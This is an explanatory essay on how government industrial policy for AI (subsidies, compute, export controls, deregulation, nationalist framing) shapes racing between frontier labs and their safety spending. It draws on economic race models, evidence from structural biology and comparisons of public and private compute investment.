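# How national industrial policy for AI affects racing between developers and investment in safety

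## What is industrial policy for AI, and how could it affect safety?

Industrial policy is government action meant to strengthen a chosen domestic industry, through money, inputs, trade rules or lighter regulation. Governments have long used it for steel, shipbuilding, aircraft and semiconductors, and in the 2020s many began using it for artificial intelligence. Their reasons include economic growth, military strength and independence from foreign suppliers. The policy may also affect safety, because the few companies that build the most capable AI models compete closely, and a carelessly built model could harm people who had no say in its development. Government support might give these companies reasons to race, which means going faster or taking more risk than they would if no rival could get ahead. It might equally give them the means to be more careful.

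*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. Under this definition, a government chooses to promote some activities and, usually without saying so, not others. Cheap electricity for AI data centres therefore counts as industrial policy, but a tax credit open to every business does not. The paper lists three standard justifications for such policies. First, some activities have benefits that a company cannot charge for, such as knowledge that spreads to its competitors or the country's security against losing a foreign supplier. Second, some investments are profitable only if other companies make complementary ones at the same time. Third, some public goods serve particular businesses, so a government building a port has to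 decide whose mine or steelworks it will serve.

The usual objections to industrial policy are that governments know too little to choose well and that companies lobby for the money. AI raises a further problem. Benefits that spill over to others are a reason to subsidise an activity, but the same AI model may also produce harms that spill over, which are a reason to tax or restrict it. A government could therefore make the industry more dangerous even if it correctly picked which companies would succeed.

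### Five kinds of tool

*AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute that is critical of these policies, uses "AI industrial policy" broadly to mean spending, investment and regulatory strategies. The collection also covers laws on chips and competition that governments did not write mainly with AI in mind. Five kinds of policy tool matter for developers.

The most familiar tool of industrial policy is money, which governments provide through grants, loans, share purchases, and procurement (buying as a customer). China's 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) national AI investment fund put roughly 980 million yuan into the model developer DeepSeek's first funding round, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

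A government can also supply inputs, including land and permits. The main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories", data centres with roughly 100,000 AI chips each (AI Now Institute, 2025). Permits can matter as much as funding. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that energy was the first gap in the American AI industry, and cited a forecast that data centres would use about 9 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. Chan mostly recommended faster permits and grid connections, which cost the government little.

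Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to foreigners, or require a licence for it. They help the domestic industry indirectly, by holding back its competitors. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

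Lighter regulation helps AI companies as a subsidy would, but it doesn't appear in a government's budget. In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the repeal also removed the conditions that Biden had attached to support for the industry.

The last kind is public framing of AI as a contest between nations. When it announced the November chip rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the hardware as "super intelligence" chips and the United States as the global leader in the field. Such framing involves no spending or restrictions, but it counts as a tool because it may change what officials, investors and engineers believe is at stake.

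A single government action can be more than one kind of industrial policy, or change from one form to another. In August 2025, the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of which consisted of grants it had already promised the company (Klaassen 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*).

### Frontier developers and their safety investment

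A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The American ones include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In April 2026, Chan estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind the American frontier. The American companies run mostly on private money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, and most public funds are small by comparison. A government can therefore often influence these companies more by changing their incentives than by funding them.

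Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and time that a developer devotes to making its models less likely to cause harm. The staff are researchers who study questions such as why a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and how to detect when it does. Many of them could work on capabilities instead, so a company that assigns them to safety gives up that work in addition to paying their salaries.

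Compute used for safety work also can't be used to earn revenue or make models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a lab that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The baseline shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, respectively, which are assumptions and not based on any lab's accounts.

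Testing also takes time. Before a release, employees and outside evaluators check a finished model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for ways around its safeguards. The delay costs more than the testers' wages, because during each month of testing the developer earns nothing from the model and a rival may release first.

Willingness to delay is the hardest part to see from outside, because it shows only when a developer holds back something it could have built or sold. Gan's measure is the reduction in danger a lab would require to accept one more month of waiting. A lab that requires a large reduction is reluctant to wait.

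Raising safety spending may reduce risk much less than slowing development. In Gan's illustrative scenario, competing labs at full speed face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab raises the safety share of its compute to 25 percent, the chance falls to about 54 percent. If the labs instead slow down together to the pace that is best for them jointly, it falls to about 4 percent. The starting figure comes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so none of these numbers is an estimate of real danger. The contrast between them also depends on Gan's assumption that months of safety research keep yielding benefits later. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge a policy by safety budgets alone. The White House accord commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it could increase what labs spend on safety without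 making any of them more willing to slow down.

### Four routes from policy to a developer's decision

Policy can change four things a developer has to consider when deciding how hard to race: what it gains by being first, what its resources cost, how close its rivals are, and what the law allows.

The prize is the extra reward that goes only to the winner. If a government promises its largest contracts to whichever company has the best model, it raises the prize and makes every month gained on competitors more valuable. If it spreads the same contracts over all qualified suppliers, the companies receive just as much money in total, but a company loses less by coming second. It is therefore hard to judge a programme's effect on racing from its budget without knowing how the money depends on rank.

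Policy also changes the cost of inputs. Cheap compute lets a developer do more of everything, but the developer decides whether to put the extra into safety unless the government attaches conditions. Juhász and colleagues note that industrial policy typically comes with conditions, either eligibility tests beforehand or targets that the company must meet afterwards. Export controls also act on inputs, by making compute scarcer for foreign developers.

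Third, industrial policy can change the number of rival developers and the gap between them. A grant can bring a new developer into the field or keep a weak one alive, and competition law can remove one. Britain allowed Google to buy the London lab DeepMind, and some influential figures in British technology later complained that the country had given away a national champion, a company that a government supports because it expects it to compete for the country. According to the AI Now Institute, one of them, the investor Ian Hogarth, asked whether Britain should buy it back. A buyback would have created a state-backed rival to whatever AI business Google kept or rebuilt. The gap also matters, because a developer with a long lead, measured in months ahead of the next one in model capability, can keep its position during a pause that would let a closer rival overtake it.

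Finally, governments can set common rules for all developers, and a developer that obeys them does not fall behind competitors that do the same. Industrial policy can weaken such rules, because strict regulation at home looks like a handicap in competing with other countries. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete each other. Max von Thun argues in the AI Now Institute's collection that this has happened in Europe, where the desire for European champions led some policymakers to work against safeguards in the EU's AI Act.

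A single policy usually affects safety in several of these ways, and their results can differ. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, two developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More performance gives a developer a better chance of winning but makes its system harder to make safe. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, and its cost is sometimes called the safety tax. A disaster hurts both developers. A government then offers cheap compute to one of them.

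At first the input route has the larger effect. Suppose, in a version of their formula, that performance and safety work each grow with the square root of compute, and that the tradeoff is steep, so each doubling of performance divides the odds of avoiding a disaster by four. If the favoured developer buys four times as much compute and splits it between performance and safety in the same proportions as before, both double. Doubling safety work doubles the odds, but doubling performance divides them by four, so overall the odds halve. A developer that began with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster, or odds of nine to one, drops to about 82 percent. In the full model both developers also reconsider how they split their compute, and the computed results still show safety falling at first unless the tradeoff is mild.

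A modest subsidy makes this race more dangerous, but an overwhelming one makes it safer. As the subsidy grows, the gap between the developers becomes the main influence on the outcome. The unsubsidised developer becomes almost unable to compete, so the favoured one no longer needs more performance to win. It can use its cheap compute for safety instead, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches certainty.

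This effect comes from a model that Jensen and colleagues solved numerically. The second half of the effect would be hard to achieve in practice, because the subsidy has to be large enough to put the rival out of contention. A government might manage that against a domestic competitor, but it would be much harder against a foreign one whose own government could match the subsidy.

### A race between companies and a race between countries

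A developer racing other companies wants to be ahead of all its rivals, but a government racing other countries wants some domestic developer to be ahead of the foreign ones and may not much mind which. If OpenAI delays a model and Google overtakes it, OpenAI falls behind but the United States does not. Company and national interests can also conflict. The AI Now Institute notes that American limits on chip exports, meant to protect the national lead, close off a huge market to American hardware companies and have left Nvidia deeply unhappy.

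The two races can also have different goals. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yet some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI. A state can therefore fund a developer for one purpose while the developer uses the money for another.

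Policy aimed at a foreign rival also affects competition between domestic developers, because governments mostly act through companies. According to Caixin, the Chinese fund's three disclosed direct investments all went to makers of large models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the video-model business Kling AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with each other as well as with American labs, so money that helps China catch up also strengthens each of them against the other.

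The national lead also limits how far a government can slow its own labs without letting another country pass them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the lead as a deadline, requiring each milestone in AI capability to arrive no later than its full-speed date plus the months of lead. For the leading country, it cites the AI Futures Project's figure of four to eight months. In Gan's scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule at the pace best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, a delay of 51. The two calculations rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that a government that refuses to let a foreign rival pass could allow its labs only a small part of that delay.

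An export control that lengthened a country's lead in AI would give its labs more time for safety work. It would not by itself make any lab slow down, because each lab's domestic rivals would be as close behind as before. The labs would spend the extra months on safety only if a common rule, or some agreement among them, made that time available. Opponents of regulation also commonly cite the contest between countries. According to the AI Now Institute, people with industry motives have since the mid-2010s invoked a US-China arms race to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability.

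## Why does competition lead developers to spend less on safety?

A developer that delays a model for safety work may lose its place in the market to a rival. The developer bears any loss itself but receives only part of the benefit, because its caution protects everyone, including the rivals that overtake it.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise ends in disaster.

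Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. A win is worth s to the team, because s is also the probability that its project succeeds, while a rival's win is worth nothing. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk, but this matters to the team only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above one half. Both cut to that level, each still wins half the time, and the risk of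 disaster is 50 percent. If both had stayed at full safety, they would have had the same chances of winning with no risk of disaster.

With enmity at 0.5, losing to a careful rival is only half as bad for a team. Neither team gains by cutting safety to get ahead, so both take every precaution. Doubling µ has the same effect, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting safety by a point raises a team's chance of winning by only half a point. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, they choose a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. A government raises enmity if it convinces its developers that a foreign victory would be a catastrophe.

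The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up. The risk is also 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, about 56 percent when each knows only its own, and about 42 percent when both know both. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the case with no knowledge was closest to AI research, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That case fits the industry less well in 2026, because developers now publish test scores for their new models.

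The model explains why careful teams might take risks that none of them wants. However, it does not represent calendar time, and it assumes that each unit of safety always reduces progress by exactly one unit. It therefore cannot show how much rivalry would speed developers up, or how large a reduction in danger they would turn down.

### How much safety a month of delay has to buy

Gan addresses both questions with the model of three competing labs described earlier. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses only how much to put into capability research. The model therefore covers one part of safety investment, the willingness to take more time.

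The model treats danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs. Delay reduces the total hazard because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. In the baseline, a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Without that learning, waiting would only prolong exposure to the hazard, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

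A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. Otherwise, the labs keep businesses of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times that amount. A lab that arrives late can still win the prize, but arriving early improves its chances. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard that the month removes is at least

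Nr + κ(N−1)π

while a common rule, which sets one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint value, accepts the month if it removes at least r. Here N is the number of labs and r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value when it comes a month later. The strength of the contest, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The prize share, π, is the part of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5.

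The formula comes from comparing what a lab loses by waiting with what it gains. If it waits a month, it loses 0.25 percent of everything it expects to own because its rewards come later. It also gives up the chance to lead two equally advanced rivals by a month, which would raise its chance of winning from 33 to about 35 percent. That increase is worth roughly 2.5 percent of what it expects to own, so the lab loses about 2.75 percent in total by waiting.

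Its gain is small because its own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard. If a month of delay by all three labs removes a certain amount of hazard, a month of delay by one of them removes a third of that amount. The lab therefore waits only if the full amount is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle, and divides it into three parts:

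- Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent. Labs under a common rule face this cost too, because their rewards also come later.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50 percent. When one lab slows down, it makes its rivals' businesses safer as well as its own, but it counts only the benefit to itself.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 percent. A lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. For the industry as a whole nothing changes, since one of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace, so a common rule ignores this gain.

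Racing labs accept another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percent of hazard, 33 times the 0.25 percent required under a common rule. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, the month must lower that chance by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, labs keep delaying until another month would lower the chance by only about a quarter of a point.

This gap between the hurdles is why development takes 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. Racing labs put half their compute into capability research, while labs under the common rule put in only 0.06 percent. The times differ less than the research shares because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a slow lab has far more compute for its later work. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 6 percent under the common rule. One lab that slowed down alone would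 achieve much less.

### A policy that triples the prize

Suppose a government promises its largest contracts to whichever lab comes first, and this triples the prize from three to nine times the value of each lab's ordinary business. This example applies Gan's formula but does not come from the paper. The prize share rises from 3/(3+3), or 0.50, to 9/(9+3), or 0.75. This raises the contest part of the hurdle from 7.5 to 11.25 percent, and the whole hurdle from about 8.3 to 12.0 percent.

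Gan also reports how the labs behave at prize shares of 0.25 and 0.75, with the strength of the contest unchanged. The table adds the hurdles, calculated in the same way.

| Prize, as a multiple of each lab's ordinary business | Prize share | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research (%) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 49 |
| 3 (baseline) | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
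| 9 | 0.75 | 12.0 | 95 | 81 |

Tripling the prize pushes the labs to the model's upper limit, where they spend everything on capability research except the fixed 5 percent for safety. This raises the chance of catastrophe by only six percentage points, because the labs were already going fast. Cutting the prize to a third lowers the chance by 26 points. A government could lower the hurdle by the same amount without shrinking the prize if it made every lab's ordinary business three times as valuable, because the hurdle depends on the ratio of the prize to the value of that business. Contracts spread across all the labs would help raise that value.

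### What the racing numbers depend on

These results depend on the assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle is 1.7 percent, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Racing labs still go faster than they would under a common rule, but racing adds 21 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 in the baseline.

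The 7.5 percent for the contest also depends on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their compute into research. Gan chose the value of κ that would make this their best choice. At that speed, a month of delay removes about 8.3 percent of hazard. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for the rest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

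This also affects the tripled prize, because the assumed racing speed fixes only the product of κ and π. If the prize share had started at 0.75, κ would have been 0.05, and tripling the prize would have raised the hurdle from about 8.3 to only 9.8 percent. A larger prize gives labs more reason to hurry in either case, but the size of the effect depends on a number that nobody has measured.

How much of the danger in the model comes from the prize depends on which force is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's 6 percent. If the externality goes first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other: a lab that counts only a third of the benefit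 of slowing down demands three times as much in return for everything it gives up, including its chance at the prize. Policies aimed at the prize and policies that make labs pay for shared harm may therefore each achieve a lot on their own, but their effects do not simply add up.

### Evidence from structural biology

Researchers can measure both haste and quality in structural biology. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Journals require teams to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, where software scores every structure on measures such as how sharp the underlying X-ray data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. The scores reflect how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance.

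Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how attractive each project was by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result. They based the predictions on facts available in advance, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

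Among ordinary university and company labs, the attractive projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race, an increase of more than 60 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The time estimate is weaker because the archive does not record the months teams spend growing protein crystals before collecting data.

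Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for important proteins because those proteins are harder to work on. They first adjusted for the size of each protein, which reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the lower quality, their work on important proteins should have suffered as much as everyone else's, but its quality fell much less, and they took slightly longer over these proteins. After subtracting the pattern in this comparison group, Hill and Stein still found that competition made teams more than four months faster and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

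Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in a survey of 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that almost certainly had no rival, and others one that almost certainly did. Those without a rival expected to take 17 months, and those with one expected to take 11. Those with a rival also planned fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their score for these was only 3.4 percent lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields found that competition shortened projects in all of them and reduced planned checks in most. These answers reflect what scientists say they would do, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied.

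Surveyed scientists who expected a rival kept most of their checks but allowed a third less time for the whole project. If AI developers respond in the same way, a list of the tests they completed would show little of competition's effect on their safety work.

Hill and Stein say their result should carry over to fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, lose a lot by coming second, and can reliably improve their work by taking more time. AI developers seem to meet the first condition, since they all pursue more capable general models. How much they lose by coming second, which κ and π represent in Gan's model, is unknown. Extra time probably improves testing, but research into why models misbehave may depend more on occasional breakthroughs.

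The two fields also differ in whether the damage from rushed work can be repaired. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality in protein structures, usually by repeating the experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. A developer can similarly repair a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody could repair a catastrophe of the kind in the race models.

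### When customers reward safety

Competition can also make products safer, because companies that buy AI want it to work and may pay more for a model that won't damage their reputation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome of a race.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. Both the developer and the businesses can reduce accidents by paying for further safety training.

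An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. For three agencies with moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a reduction in accident costs is worth about 1.7 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the three together. The difference comes out of its rivals' profits, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Labs in the race models also gain at their rivals' expense, but the advantage goes to the fastest lab rather than the safest.

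In some versions of the model, however, stronger competition lowers total safety investment because it reduces the agencies' profits, which leaves them with less reason to invest. The developer may also invest too little, because it bargains over its fees and so receives only part of the value that its safety work creates for the agencies. The model has only one developer, so it does not cover races between developers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

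Whether competition helps or harms safety depends largely on who suffers when something goes wrong. A business harmed by its chatbot's mistakes will look for a better chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms fall on people who are not customers. Companies have less reason to prevent these harms. If someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a person without their consent, the victim suffers, but the paying user got what they wanted. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of the same problem. Even the common rule in Gan's model is based only on the labs' own losses. Counting the public's losses as well would justify months of delay that the labs would jointly refuse.

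## Do subsidies and cheap computing make AI development safer or riskier?

Cheap compute could make AI safer if developers spend the savings on more safety work, or more dangerous if they spend them on better performance. Jensen and colleagues use a model of competing developers to show when the second effect outweighs the first.

### From compute to safety

Let Xp be the compute that a developer uses for performance and Xs the compute that it uses for safety. Two formulas, which economists call production functions, turn the compute into results:

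p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

The first formula gives the performance of the developer's system, p. The second gives s, the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety work and performance work, respectively. The exponents α and β determine how quickly results grow with compute. When an exponent is 0.5, results grow with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example.

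The exponent θ measures the strength of the tradeoff between safety and performance. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster. The steep tradeoff in the earlier example had a θ of 2. Where customers reject unsafe products, the tradeoff could be weak, or θ could even be negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

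The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, so a developer with twice its rival's performance wins two thirds of the time. If there is a disaster, nobody collects the prize and each developer also loses d. They pay for their compute in either case.

The model has two versions. In one, each developer has its own risk of causing a disaster, and the outcome is safe only if all of them avoid one. In the other, only the winner can cause a disaster. The choice of version matters most when a careless developer is behind. Suppose the leader has a 75 percent chance of winning and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while its rival has only a 50 percent chance of avoiding one. If both can cause a disaster, the chance of a safe outcome is 45 percent (0.9 × 0.5). If only the winner can, the chance is 80 percent (0.75 × 0.9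 + 0.25 × 0.5), because the careless developer usually loses.

The first version applies to accidents that can happen during development, such as a model escaping from a test, while the second applies to a danger that comes only from the most powerful system.

### When more expensive compute makes AI safer

Suppose the price of compute rises for everyone, and each developer buys less but splits it in the same proportions as before. Putting the first formula into the second shows what happens to the odds:

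s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds are multiplied by c^(α−θβ). Less compute (c < 1) therefore improves the odds only if θβ > α. This gives the model's first result, that when the developers are identical, more expensive compute increases safety if and only if θ > α/β. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the derivation and the computed results both support the version given here.

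Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. Each developer starts with nine-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster (a 90% chance), and then its compute is halved. If θ is 2, the odds rise to about 12.7 to one (about 93%), because the lower-performing system is so much easier to secure that less safety work is enough. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to one (about 88%), because the lost safety work matters more than the lower performance.

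Real developers would also reconsider how they split compute between safety and performance. A developer whose odds have improved gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute to performance. If the price doubles and the developers lose only the prize in a disaster, the model's equations give odds of about 10.6 when θ is 2 and 8.0 when θ is 0.5. The adjustment makes both effects smaller but doesn't reverse either of them.

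A subsidy for the whole industry has the opposite effect to the price rise. It makes AI more dangerous if the tradeoff is steep and safer if the tradeoff is mild, so the effect depends on three exponents that are hard to measure. Many experiments have found that the performance of neural networks grows with compute roughly as assumed in the first formula. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety grows with compute. They cite one encouraging result from 2022, in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained only to be helpful. But that experiment tested chatbots' answers, so it gives little idea of how θ would behave for systems capable of causing a catastrophe.

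The model also treats compute as the only input. If safety work depends more on scarce researchers than on chips, extra compute helps it little, and α is low. That lowers the threshold α/β, so cheaper compute is more likely to do harm. In that case, a government could do more for safety by training researchers than by building data centres.

### Subsidies for one developer

Governments can also give cheap compute to a single developer. As described earlier, a modest subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while one large enough to put the rival out of contention makes it safe. The result for large subsidies depends on two assumptions.

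One assumption is that a disaster harms developers beyond the loss of the prize. Otherwise, a rival with almost no chance of winning would have almost no reason to invest in safety, yet its carelessness would still be dangerous in the version of the model where every developer can cause a disaster.

The other assumption is that developers want performance only to win. If the favoured developer also values having advanced AI sooner, it has a reason to keep improving performance after its rival drops out, and Jensen and colleagues concede that the result is then no longer strictly true. The assumption fits real labs badly because a better model brings in more revenue even when no competitor is close.

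Most governments could not afford such a large subsidy, so it matters which developer gets a smaller one. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halves the price of compute for one of two developers, the stronger of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. When the tradeoff is very steep, subsidising neither is safest. If the government still subsidises one, choosing the stronger developer does less harm, because a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader. When the tradeoff is somewhat weaker, subsidising the stronger developer is better than any alternative they tested, including no subsidy.

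When the tradeoff is mild, which developer it is safer to help depends on who can cause a disaster. If every developer can, helping the weaker one is safer, because a wide gap would lead it to cut corners. If only the winner can, helping the stronger one remains safer unless θ is below −1.

Governments that want a national champion often have to support a company that is behind the foreign leader. In the model, this is more dangerous than supporting the leader whenever the tradeoff is steep.

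Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the more careful developer can be less safe than subsidising a less careful one, depending on why the developer is careful. In one set of tests, one developer correctly believes that safety is expensive, and the other underestimates its cost. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is safer when the other is extremely overconfident, but subsidising the overconfident developer can be safer when it is only somewhat overconfident. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one is not guaranteed to be safer, even when their beliefs differ greatly.

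In another set of tests, the careful developer is the one that would lose more in a disaster. Subsidizing the less careful developer is then better under many conditions. In one example, where one developer would lose twice as much as the other, it is better however steep the tradeoff is. This is because the less careful developer reacts more strongly to competition. When its careful rival gets cheap compute, it cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for that. When the less careful developer gets the compute, it feels less pressure and can invest more in safety, while its rival cuts safety by less to catch up.

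This argument against small subsidies based on reputation is weaker for a developer that cares about safety for its own sake, because everyone in the model wants to win and values safety only as a way to keep the prize and avoid losses from a disaster.

All these results come from a computer search. The program guesses each developer's spending, finds each one's best reply to the other, and repeats this until neither would gain by changing. Jensen and colleagues accepted a claim if it held at every combination of exponents, prices and costs that they tried. They call these claims robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. The condition θ > α/β has firmer support than the others because the algebra above explains it. The model covers only a single round of competition, in which no developer can enter or leave.

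### Public money next to private spending

The subsidies in these tests are far larger than those in real programmes. Halving the price of compute for a large American developer would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times its level two years earlier. Including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would bring it to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives a total of $957 billion for nine American and Chinese cloud companies.

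The European Union's gigafactories are a large public programme, but small in comparison. In July 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. Four are to have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The advertised cost is €30 billion. About €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026).

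Much of the public share is not yet certain. Open Future found that only about €1 billion of EU money was firm, with member states expected to match it. The rest depended on a future EU budget that governments had not agreed. In November, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, moved one of its two bid deadlines to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their own budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

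By Fitzgerald's count, the four American companies invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. The EU's entire planned contribution would pay for about five days of investment at that rate, and the firm part of it, if matched, would pay for about one day.

Such sums would hardly affect the average price of compute. Getting the four companies to buy 5 percent more compute would cost a government around $36 billion a year, roughly three times the EU's planned contribution. Even then, the effect in Jensen and colleagues' model would be slight. With α and β at 0.5, a steep tradeoff of 2 and a fixed split, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster would fall from 9 to about 8.8, or from a 90 percent chance to 89.8 percent. With a mild tradeoff, safety would improve just as slightly.

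Public money could have more influence if a government concentrated it on one developer that was short of compute. The EU plan mostly supports a wider group. The public contribution is a guarantee to buy computing time, and the intended users include researchers, public authorities and small businesses. This guarantee may help the builders raise private money, but it does not back a particular European lab in the race.

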